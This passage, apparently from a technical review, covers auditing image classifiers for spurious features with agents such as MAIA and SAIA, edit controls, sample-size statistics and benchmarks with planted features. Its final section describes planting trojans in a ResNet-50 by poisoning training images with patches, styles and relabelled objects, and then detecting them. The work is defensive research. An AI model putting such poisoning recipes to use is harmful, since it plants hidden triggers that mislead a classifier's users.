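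MAIA tended to favour its first guess and to draw conclusions from too few pictures. To reduce this bias, it can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which isn't given the guess, describe the pictures. The editing program also sometimes failed to follow instructions, especially to remove things. Asking it to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt was more reliable than asking it to remove the bow tie. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA doesn't find one.

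### SAIA: testing the conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a compulsory test of the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has six actions:

1. Give the classifier a picture and read the score.
2. Retrieve the highest-scoring pictures from a fixed collection.
3. Generate pictures from written descriptions.
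4. Edit a picture according to a written instruction.
5. Summarise in words what several pictures have in common.
6. Display pictures, scores and notes in a log that it can consult later.

The user names a class, such as "teddy bear". SAIA lists possible features, writes a program to test them, reads the scores and updates the list. When it settles on a conclusion, the self-evaluation begins:

1. A separate copy of the language model reads the conclusion and writes 20 descriptions of pictures. All 20 include the target object, but only the first ten include the claimed feature.
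2. An image generator draws the pictures.
3. The classifier scores them.
4. If the first ten score sufficiently higher on average, SAIA stops. Otherwise it receives the pictures and scores, along with ten high-scoring real pictures, and starts another round.

The instructions for the new round attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", which may make the language model more willing to reject it. SAIA stops after at most ten rounds, usually after two to four.

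In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The self-evaluation showed that some scores did not fit this conclusion, and that pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest. Classrooms often contain children, which explains the first conclusion. SAIA replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" and tested that next.

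All of this requires only the classifier's scores. Ten rounds cost about $3 in language model fees and take 10 to 20 minutes each. Finding the best pictures among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost another $120 at the query price used earlier, but one pass provides the scores for every class.

### What the self-evaluation can miss

The self-evaluation compares different pictures, so it can confirm a feature that the classifier ignores. Suppose SAIA reports that the boat classifier relies on sky when it relies on water, and the generator adds water to 90% of boats with sky and 10% of boats without sky. Pictures with sky will then score 0.82 on average and those without it 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sky claim predicts 18 of the 20 answers correctly, only two fewer than the correct claim.

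SAIA can edit pictures during its experiments, which would distinguish the effect of sky from that of water if the edit changes nothing else. But it can stop without doing so. An investigator could add this step by editing the claimed feature into ten pictures that lack it.

Testing many claims makes it more likely that a worthless one will do well by chance. If each prediction were a coin toss, a worthless claim would have a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 answers right. With ten such claims, the chance that at least one does this well is 19%. The final claim is therefore worth testing again on new pictures.

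*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for biases in language models' decisions. The program proposes concepts, creates two versions of each input, and tests the concepts on progressively larger samples. It drops unpromising concepts early and corrects for the number it has tested to guard against chance findings. In decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, it found effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing, as well as known biases such as gender and race. Image agents could use the same procedure.

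### A benchmark of 130 composed models

Nobody knows every feature that a real classifier uses, so Li and colleagues built 130 models that depend on known features. Each combines an object detector with a second program that detects a chosen feature.

| What the picture shows | Score |
|---|---|
| No target object | A low random number |
| Target object with the feature | The object detector's score |
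| Target object without the feature | A reduced score |

For example, one model gives a bird a full score only when the bird is on a beach. The 18 kinds of preference cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and the sex or age of the person with the object. Thirty models reverse a stereotype. One of these gives aprons a higher score when men wear them.

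The researchers describe α, the strength of the preference, inconsistently. In the main text, they define it as the number that multiplies the score when the feature is missing, and say that a higher α means a stronger preference. But multiplying by 0.9 barely changes a score, so a higher α would mean a weaker preference. They describe α = 1 as "no discount" in an appendix, which fits the multiplication. But they then report that accuracy falls only slightly for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5, which contradicts that definition.

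Most of the results make sense if the models multiply the score by 1 − α. A missing feature would then lower a detector score of 0.8 to 0.08 when α is 0.9, and to 0.40 when α is 0.5. This agrees with the researchers' description of 0.9 as the harsher setting, and with their finding that the models' preferences were easier to detect at that setting. Anyone reusing the benchmark should check the formula in the code first.

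### How well SAIA did

Li and colleagues measured each description with a predictiveness score:

predictiveness = number of pictures whose high or low score the description predicts / 20

As in the self-evaluation, the description should predict high scores for ten generated pictures and low scores for the other ten. The score for a single model has a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true value is 80%, but averaging over 130 models removes most of this noise.

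The evaluation compared SAIA with three alternatives. The Milan-style method describes the highest-scoring real pictures and runs no experiments. The MAIA-style agent uses the same tools and language model as SAIA but never tests its conclusion. The multi-agent method runs ten such agents and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness. SAIA's average score rose over the rounds, exceeded those of all three alternatives at both strengths, and came close to the score of a correct description. Its lead over the multi-agent method suggests that responding to failed predictions helps more than repeated guessing.

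This comparison favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA's self-evaluation is almost the same test. Li and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the planted feature. When the planted preference was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each alternative in 59% to 62% of comparisons. This lead is modest, but GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right, which pulls the figures towards 50%. For an obvious preference, describing the highest-scoring pictures may be nearly as good and costs much less.

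### When a model uses two features

Another ten models each had two planted features. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the other five accepted either one.

| Models | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Both required | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Either suffices | MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |
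| Either suffices | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |

SAIA found both features in four of the five models of one kind (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%) and in one of the five models of the other kind (20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 72%).

Li and colleagues suggest SAIA did badly on the "either suffices" models because it stops after finding one feature. That can't be the whole reason, since SAIA found neither feature in three of the five models. They also note that the agents had trouble isolating the features. For the model that accepted wood or a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings.

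The high-scoring pictures may explain this. If a model requires both features, all its high-scoring pictures show wooden benches on beaches, so both features are easy to spot. If either feature is enough, and wood and beaches each appear independently in half of all bench pictures, then each appears in only two thirds of the high-scoring ones. A summary of what all these high-scoring pictures have in common would therefore include neither feature.

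Once someone suspects both features, testing all four combinations of present and absent settles the question. The scores below assume a detector score of 0.8, which is reduced to a tenth when the condition isn't met.

| Bench | Both required | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, in a city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

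Testing ten pictures of each kind takes 40 queries and costs about ten cents at the price used earlier. Li and colleagues propose a search that branches and continues after the first discovery, which would routinely test such combinations.

### CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also studied two widely used models whose preferences nobody had planted. They were CLIP, whose score measures how well a picture matches a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for driving. The researchers then collected real photographs with and without each claimed feature. The table gives the average score for each group, with the feature first.

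| Model and object | Claimed feature | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference kept its direction in real photographs, but the sizes changed a lot. The gap for teachers fell by more than half, while the gap for cyclists became five times as large. In another CLIP test, on wine glasses, the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.01.

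The pedestrian result would matter most for safety, because people also cross where there is no crosswalk. However, the photographs with and without a crosswalk may differ in other ways. For instance, people at a crosswalk may be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. Painting the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be a better test, provided the edit passes its own checks.

A classifier's preference for a feature can be justified. For example, a classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult in a picture is a teacher. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to decide which preferences are faults.

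### Guesses, generators and simulated features

A language model learns from its training text which things usually occur together, and this may bias its guesses. SAIA did worse on the models that reversed stereotypes, and Li and colleagues think these learned associations are a likely cause. More rounds still improved its descriptions of these models, so the experiments corrected some wrong expectations.

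To check whether SAIA's guesses were too narrow, the researchers measured how similar the guesses were to one another. The average similarity was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of all the benchmark models. The guesses were therefore varied, but they could still all miss the same feature. SAIA's instructions also give two example preferences, for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. Because 58 of the planted preferences are for colours or settings, these examples may have helped more on the benchmark than they would in a real audit.

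Image generators also have biases. When asked for a person wearing a tie, SAIA's generator almost always drew a man. Li and colleagues studied the effect of this bias using a model that responded more strongly to ties on men. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's descriptions with "a man" or "a woman", varying the share of men from none to all. SAIA found the model's preference every time, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because there was less contrast between them. The experiment covered only one model, and the generator could draw both sexes.

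In another test, Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's descriptions with blank ones, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and often edited a real picture instead. These errors were obvious, though, and a subtle error, such as a rare disease drawn slightly wrong, would be much harder to catch. They acknowledge that poor image generation limits SAIA on rare or unfamiliar content.

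The benchmark doesn't test SAIA on every kind of real feature. Each planted feature has to be something an existing program can recognise, usually from a short written description, so the benchmark has no features that are hard to put into words. Its object detectors may also have biases of their own. If an agent correctly reported one of these, GPT-4 would mark the agent's answer as further from the planted one. Classifiers trained to contain trojans are closer to real ones because the network itself learns the planted feature. Li and colleagues chose composed models because these let them set the feature and its strength exactly, and they offer the CLIP and YOLOv8 findings as evidence that SAIA also works on ordinary models.

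### Would a stronger language model help?

SAIA's published results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so they probably understate what such an agent can do now. A better model should write better experiments and misread fewer images, but it can't fix an image generator that produces the wrong image.

More freedom to experiment doesn't always help either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain components inside language models. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, but did about as well as the same model reading a fixed set of results once. Opus had also memorised published findings in at least one of the six tasks, and could guess others from superficial clues.

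Their tasks concerned network internals, but guessing is just as easy with image classes. For example, anyone might guess that a model associates teachers with classrooms. A useful control is to give the language model only the class name, ask which features the classifier probably uses, and compare these guesses with the agent's findings. If they match, the findings may still be true, but they are no evidence that the experiments contributed anything. SAIA's success on some models with reversed stereotypes is more convincing because guessing from the class name would usually give the wrong answer.

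*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a version of MAIA's design for smaller models that run locally, with 25 rounds to name each visual concept inside a network. According to a review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agents can work from behaviour alone, and current tools for reading a network's internals haven't clearly improved their results.

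## Checking that a feature really moves the classifier

A candidate feature, whether it comes from an expert or a language model, is still a guess about the classifier. An investigator can confirm or reject it in six steps:

1. Write down the prediction, including the class, the direction of the change and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Take fresh images that played no part in finding the feature. Add the feature to images that lack it, and remove it from images that have it.
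3. Make control edits that change the same images by the same amount but leave the feature alone.
4. Have a separate program, or a person who doesn't know the prediction, record what each edit changed.
5. Score unedited photographs that show the feature without the object, and the object without the feature.
6. Report the average effect with an interval, and allow for the number of candidates tested.

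The agent built by Li and colleagues already tests its claims by editing and generating images, which covers part of step 2.

The predicted effect needs a minimum size because a large enough sample can make even a trivial effect statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a text classifier as using a pattern only if removing the pattern lowered the associated label's score by more than 0.03 and chance was an unlikely explanation. For three patterns that BERT used, the drop in RoBERTa's score was below this limit in all three training runs.

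Adding and removing a feature can give different results. Suppose either a hull or water is enough to get a high score from one version of the boat classifier. Adding water to an empty car park raises the score, but removing the water from under a boat doesn't change it, because the hull is still there. The results can also differ if the editing program adds things well but removes them badly.

### How sky gets the credit for water

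Sky has no effect on the original boat classifier. Suppose a program adds sky to 100 pictures that have neither sky nor water, and also paints water into 40 of them.

| What the edit added | Pictures | Average change in "boat" score |
|---|---|---|
| Sky only | 60 | 0 |
| Sky and water | 40 | 0.612 |
| All edits | 100 | 0.245 |

Sky appears to raise the score by 0.245, more than a hull does. Recording where water appeared exposes the mistake, because the scores of the other 60 pictures stay the same. When several things change at once, a regression can separate them:

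change in score = a + b₁ × (water appeared) + b₂ × (second side change) + …

Here a is the effect of sky without any of the recorded side changes. In this example a is 0 and b₁ is 0.612.

The investigator can also hold the water fixed, either by copying the original pixels back everywhere except in the sky or by using pictures that already contain water. In pictures that already contain water, adding sky leaves the score at 0.731 without a hull and 0.881 with one. This is safer than measuring the water and correcting for it with a regression, which can only account for side changes that somebody recorded.

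Editing one feature often changes others that are correlated with it in the data, so those are the ones to look at for side changes. In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) studied edits meant to add fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. A classifier scored 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart, before and after each edit. Findings that usually accompany the fluid tended to change most. The median change was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the side changes reduced it to 0.20, and the edits still added fluid almost as steadily. But the same classifier guided the edits and measured the result, so some of this improvement is automatic. An audit should measure side changes with a detector that wasn't used in the editing.

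An average over many features can hide the one that matters. *CASL* (2026) proposes this ratio:

precision = average change in the intended feature / average change in all other features

Suppose sky appears in all 100 pictures, water appears in 40, and 19 other features never change. The average side change is 0.4/20 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. The ratio is high even though the water accounts for the entire effect on the score. Reporting each side change separately is better.

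*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) measures how much the pixels change outside the region the edit was supposed to alter. This would flag the new water even if nobody had thought to look for it, but a person would still have to identify what had changed.

### Control edits

Some of the change in a score may come from editing as such. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, dealt with this when they studied how models that both interpret and generate images represent small differences. For each edit, they made a control image by altering the same region by the same amount without the change in meaning. They measured the amount as:

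size of edit = √( average over the region of (new pixel value − old pixel value)² )

In one study, a response counted as strong only if it was more than twice the response to the control. For sky, the control could be a change of brightness or texture in the upper part of the picture. The effect of sky is then the score for the image with sky minus the score for the control image.

This control doesn't reveal whether a generator tends to add other features along with the intended one, so it helps to add a second control in which the same generator makes a visible but irrelevant change. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports such controls for models that judge how persuasive an image is. In every setup tested, edits to the evidence a model had cited moved its judgement in the expected direction more often than random edits or irrelevant visible edits did. Only the excess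 over these controls suggests that the model relied on the evidence it had cited.

### Recording what changed

The people who check the edits shouldn't know which ones are controls. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how diffusion models work internally, describes a protocol that would also suit classifier audits. Annotators compared two images and answered one question by choosing from a fixed list, without knowing which condition had produced the second image. On items labelled by three people, agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.71 to 0.80 (Cohen's kappa).

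Annotators sometimes report changes that aren't there. The labelling instructions for *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) therefore call for hiding placebos (copies with no visible change) among the 180 items. If annotators report new water in 5% of placebos, a 5% rate among the sky edits is no evidence that those edits add water. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* used real images for a similar purpose. They made up 60 of the 240 pairs that each reader saw. Its automatic detector for changes in a patient's apparent sex was less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. Its failure to detect a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

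For text, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite the sentences and Qwen3-32B check the meaning. Because the two models come from different developers, they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied what makes gender classifiers fail. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and gender, and had people check every image. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers adjusted the generator's directions to reduce this, then used people's ratings of seven attributes in a regression to allow for the changes that remained. Earrings may also have affected the results, but nobody had rated them.

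### Intervals and sample size

For n paired edits whose individual changes have a standard deviation s, the 95% interval is:

average change ± t × s/√n

For 100 edits, t is 1.98. In the sky example, s is 0.301, so the interval runs from 0.185 to 0.305. It excludes 0 by a wide margin, although the true effect is 0. With 10,000 edits, the interval would narrow to between 0.239 and 0.251 but still be centered on the wrong number, because it accounts only for sampling error and not for the effect of water that the generator added.

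To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d, an investigator needs about this many edits:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

With 20 candidates, the calculation also has to allow for chance findings. If none of the 20 has an effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes 0. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by 20, which means using 99.75% intervals and replacing 1.96 with 3.02. The table assumes that s is 0.3.

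| True effect | Edits needed for one candidate | Edits needed for each of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 280 | 540 |
| 0.02 | 1,770 | 3,360 |

Testing 20 candidates with 540 edits each takes 21,600 queries, or about 52 dollars at the price used earlier. Checking the 10,800 edited images would cost far more, about 5,200 dollars if each image gets 40 ratings at 1.2 cents apiece, as in Balakrishnan and colleagues' study. It makes sense to check a random sample of the edits first and rate the rest only for features that change by accident.

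The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It starts from each candidate's p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and accepts that candidate and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted candidates should then be false. Ravuru and Srivastava used this procedure to select patterns associated with a label, and then required each association to reappear in sentences they had held back.

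All these formulas assume independent edits. Ten edits of one photograph don't count as ten photographs, so their changes should be averaged first.

### Photographs that nobody has edited

Unedited photographs avoid the generator's mistakes. For the boat classifier, the two most useful groups are photographs of lakes without boats, which score 0.731, and of boats on trailers, which score 0.269. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a text version of the test on lakes without boats before paying for any rewrites. They took sentences that contained a pattern but didn't have the label it usually signals, and checked whether the classifier still predicted that label unusually often.

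In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs that show a feature without the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car or eucalyptus without a koala. They first found 322 spurious features in 233 classes by examining a network's internals, then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. Some photographs of bees on a feeder were classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

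They measured reliance by the AUC, which here is the chance that a random photograph of the class gets a higher score for that class than a random photograph of the feature alone. The AUC is 1 if the classifier separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it guesses.

| Classifier | Training images | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial noise | ImageNet | 0.630 |
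| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | A larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Several larger collections | 0.919 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which may be why ConvNeXt-L improved after training on it.

These results confirm that the features can mislead classifiers, but they don't show how often. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the wrong class. They had also ranked the candidate photographs by how strongly each one activated the ResNet-50 in the table, so that model's low AUC is partly due to the selection. Someone who wants to know how often feeders lead to "hummingbird" should collect pictures of feeders without consulting any classifier.

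Groups of real photographs can also differ in other ways. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that in photo collections used to compare how models treat men and women, the objects, colours and background all gave clues to the person's gender, and the objects gave the strongest. An investigator can check for such clues in the same way, by training a simple program to tell the two groups apart without showing it the feature. If it succeeds, the groups need closer matching.

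Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament and on generated faces. In the photographs, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. In the generated faces, skin colour had no consistent effect, but short hair increased the errors for women. Hair length and skin colour were correlated in the photographs, so the photographs alone couldn't show which one mattered. The generated faces suggest that short hair, rather than skin colour, explains the higher error rate for dark-skinned women in the photographs.

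### Swapping the background

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto another background changes the surroundings while keeping the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with nine broad ImageNet classes, such as "dog" and "vehicle". For a ResNet-50 network, the results were:

| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% |
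| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |

A mismatched background lowers accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy falls by 19.9 points between the first and last rows, but 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, probably because of flaws in the cutting and pasting. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, the effect of the mismatch ranged from 6 to 14 points.

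The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made a network predict the background's class. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to the average effect.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, gradually varied the mismatch between object and background. They pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 composite pictures, then tested 35 networks on them. Average accuracy fell by 14.46 percentage points from the most closely related backgrounds to the least related ones.

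They then checked whether something else had changed along with the mismatch. They tested 18 properties, such as the object's size, position and outline, and none had a correlation with the mismatch above 0.027. After a regression controlled for position, size and differences in difficulty among backgrounds and cut-outs, the fall was 9.93 points. All 35 networks still did worse as the mismatch grew, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Visible edges around the pasted objects explained almost none of the remaining decline.

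Contrary to the average, accuracy rose with the mismatch on some backgrounds, mostly scenes related to people. The measure of mismatch came from the weights of ten classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different pattern. The result therefore applies to classes that classifiers treat as different, and people may group those classes differently.

To test water in particular, the boat experiment should include both boats and cars, each pasted onto several backgrounds with water and several without. If water raises the "boat" score for cars too, the classifier isn't just recognising boats better in familiar surroundings.

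### False and missed findings

| Cause | Usual result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral change | A false finding | The effect disappears when the other feature stays fixed |
| Hidden adversarial noise | A false finding | The score changes although nobody sees a relevant change, and the edit fails on a copy of the classifier |
| Unnatural input | A false or missed finding | Control edits change the score about as much, or unrelated classes win |
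| Feature missing from the generator or the image pool | A missed finding | Few edited or collected images actually show the feature |

Hidden noise is more of a problem for some classifiers than for others. Bender and colleagues found that 91.0% of DiME's successful edits for an ordinary smile classifier also changed the answer of a newly trained copy, compared with the 12.4% reported earlier for the classifier trained with copyright tags. So a good result on one classifier doesn't show that the same editing method is safe on another. Bender and Morik count successes on both classifiers as a share of all attempted edits, which gives lower figures that aren't directly comparable with these.

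A failed edit on the copy is only a warning, because the copy may never have learned a rare feature that the original classifier uses. Someone without a copy can shrink the edited images slightly and enlarge them again, then do the same to the unedited ones. This should preserve a visible feature but will often remove faint noise.

Unnatural images are easier to deal with because they can be removed. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that people rated as likely to be fake, and faces whose gender, skin colour or hair length was ambiguous, leaving 5,713 of 8,000. Running the analysis with and without the unnatural images shows whether the result depends on them.

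A classifier can seem not to rely on a feature because the test pictures rarely show it, in which case the right conclusion is that the feature was not tested. If the generator draws water in only one out of ten pictures when asked to, water's measured effect shrinks from 0.612 to 0.061. Photo collections can have similar gaps. The parliamentary photographs included few men with long hair and few light-skinned women with short hair, so they provided little evidence about either group.

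### When a feature can't be changed alone

A reflection of a hull needs both a hull and water. An investigator can remove the reflection and leave the water, but can't add a reflection to a picture of dry land. The investigator can therefore measure the effect of reflections only in pictures that already contain water, and a report should state this limit.

Sometimes features can be changed only as a group. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed all the suspect patterns in a text at once. In a test on online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, both networks seemed to use all ten patterns. When they removed one pattern at a time and kept the others, BERT seemed to use only nine. They treat the joint effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. This holds if the patterns move the score in the same direction, but if one raises the score and another lowers it, removing both can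 make each look weaker than it is.

It can also be unclear whether a side change is a mistake. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that the feature itself causes. Rain makes roads wet, for example, so adjusting for wet roads removes part of rain's effect on a picture. That adjustment suits a measure of how much the classifier relies on rain itself, but a test of how it will behave in bad weather should include the wet roads.

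Zhou similarly distinguishes controlling one finding from simulating a disease. Fluid around the lungs can occur together with partial collapse of the lung. An edit that adds only the fluid tests the classifier's response to fluid, but it may show a combination that doctors seldom see, and the classifier's output may then be arbitrary. An edit that changes both is more realistic but can't show which finding changed the score. Where both edits are possible, both results should be reported together. If only the second is possible, the effect should be attributed to the two findings together.

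## Testing the methods on classifiers with known flaws

Checking suspected features one at a time can't show how often a method misses features, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary classifier uses. Researchers therefore plant a feature themselves. For example, they train a classifier to answer "cicada" when a picture contains a fork, then see whether people who haven't been told about the fork can find it using the method.

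With a planted feature, researchers can score explanations on whether they are correct. Bender and colleagues point out that earlier tests of counterfactual images concentrated on picture quality and on keeping the changes small. They argue that correctly revealing what the classifier uses matters more than producing a beautiful image.

### Twelve planted features

Casper and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in 2023. They took a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, tampered with a small share of the training pictures, and trained the network for two more passes through the whole set. This planted 12 trojans, which are features that each trigger a wrong class the researchers had picked at random. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

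| Type of trigger | How they planted it | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images and changed the label | Smiley emoji, "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the style of another picture and changed the label | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | Changed the label of about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained an object | Fork, "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

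Each patch covered about 8% of the picture. The researchers varied its colours and position and blurred its edges so that the network would learn the emoji and not just a sharp border. Half of the patches and styles changed the network's label only in pictures of one class. A green star, for instance, made the network label wallets as "orangutan". The researchers also added the star to pictures of other things without changing their labels, so that the network would learn this restriction.

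### Saliency maps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a planted patch. Each method had to mark what had affected the classifier. Its score was the correlation between its saliency map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which traces outlines without running the classifier.

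Only occlusion, the sliding square described earlier, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. Five other methods, including LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

Five of the six methods that need only the classifier's scores beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten that use gradients. But a square patch is an ideal target for methods that slide a square over the image. The scoring is also rough, because the mask covers the whole patch. If the network recognises the emoji by its eyes, a correct map that marks only the eyes gets a low score.

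### Drawing the trigger from scratch

Synthesis methods don't need a picture that contains the trigger, and Casper and colleagues tested nine of them:

- Four versions of feature visualization aimed at either the class score or units inside the network. They described the picture either as a sum of waves (Fourier) or through a small network that computes colours from positions (CPPN).
- TABOR searched for small triggers, and adversarial patches worked directly on the pixels of a patch.
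- The other three, described earlier, were SNAFUE and two versions of robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), one adjusting a generator's internal values and the other its weights.

For each trigger, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. Every question offered eight possible triggers, so a random guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

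| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Class score, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Internal units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Class score, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| RFLA, adjusted weights | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
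| RFLA, adjusted internal values | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The group that saw everything had the best score, 49%, but its small lead over the best single method could be due to chance. Some of its correct answers were lucky guesses. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger picked one of the eight options at random, about 42% recognised it.

Combining methods helps because they fail on different triggers. With one version of RFLA, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with only 1% with the other version. For a strawberry patch, the figures were 10% and 69%. Choosing the best method for each trigger would give an average of 72%, but an investigator can't do that without already knowing the answers. The group that saw all the pictures also saw the misleading ones.

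Some pictures made people do worse than if they had guessed. When people saw the CPPN pictures for the class score, none of the 100 recognised the wood grain style. Blind guessing would produce this result in fewer than two surveys per million, so the pictures must have pointed them towards a wrong option. The group that saw all nine methods also did worse than chance on the styles.

TABOR had the highest average for styles, at only 27%. Its triggers could cover the whole picture in these questions, which may have helped, since a style changes the whole picture rather than just a small square, as a patch does.

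Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried CLIP as a judge. Its average confidence in the correct trigger ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, and they concluded that people were better judges. CLIP was released in 2021, and current vision-language models would probably do better. A team that wants to use one should first compare its answers with people's on a sample of the questions.

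### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited other teams to beat these results in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a $4,000 prize for the best score above 49% on the 12 known triggers, and $1,000 for each of four further natural triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

For the first task, each team submitted ten pictures or captions per trigger, and the organisers surveyed 100 people with eight-option questions as before. RFLA-Gen2 won and beat the previous record of 49%. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and prototype generation fourth. TextCAVs was the only one of the four that produced words instead of pictures. FEUD's pictures were the most realistic, but they didn't help people most.

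The second task was closer to a real audit because entrants had to name the trigger themselves, without a list of options. They had one guess per trigger and could use any means they liked. Casper and colleagues report these guesses:

| Method | Spoon ("lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
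| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each found all four triggers, FEUD and prototype generation each found three, and SNAFUE found one. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents its result as evidence that the method suits interactive debugging, in which a person tests one suspicion after another. TextCAVs can also run automatically by comparing the classifier with an ordinary ImageNet network, much as RFLA-Gen2 compares it with a clean copy.

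Some of the guesses marked wrong may describe features the classifier does use. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network may well use both. The organisers could mark these guesses wrong because they had asked only for the planted feature. An auditor would have to test separately whether the network uses boxing gloves before ruling them out.

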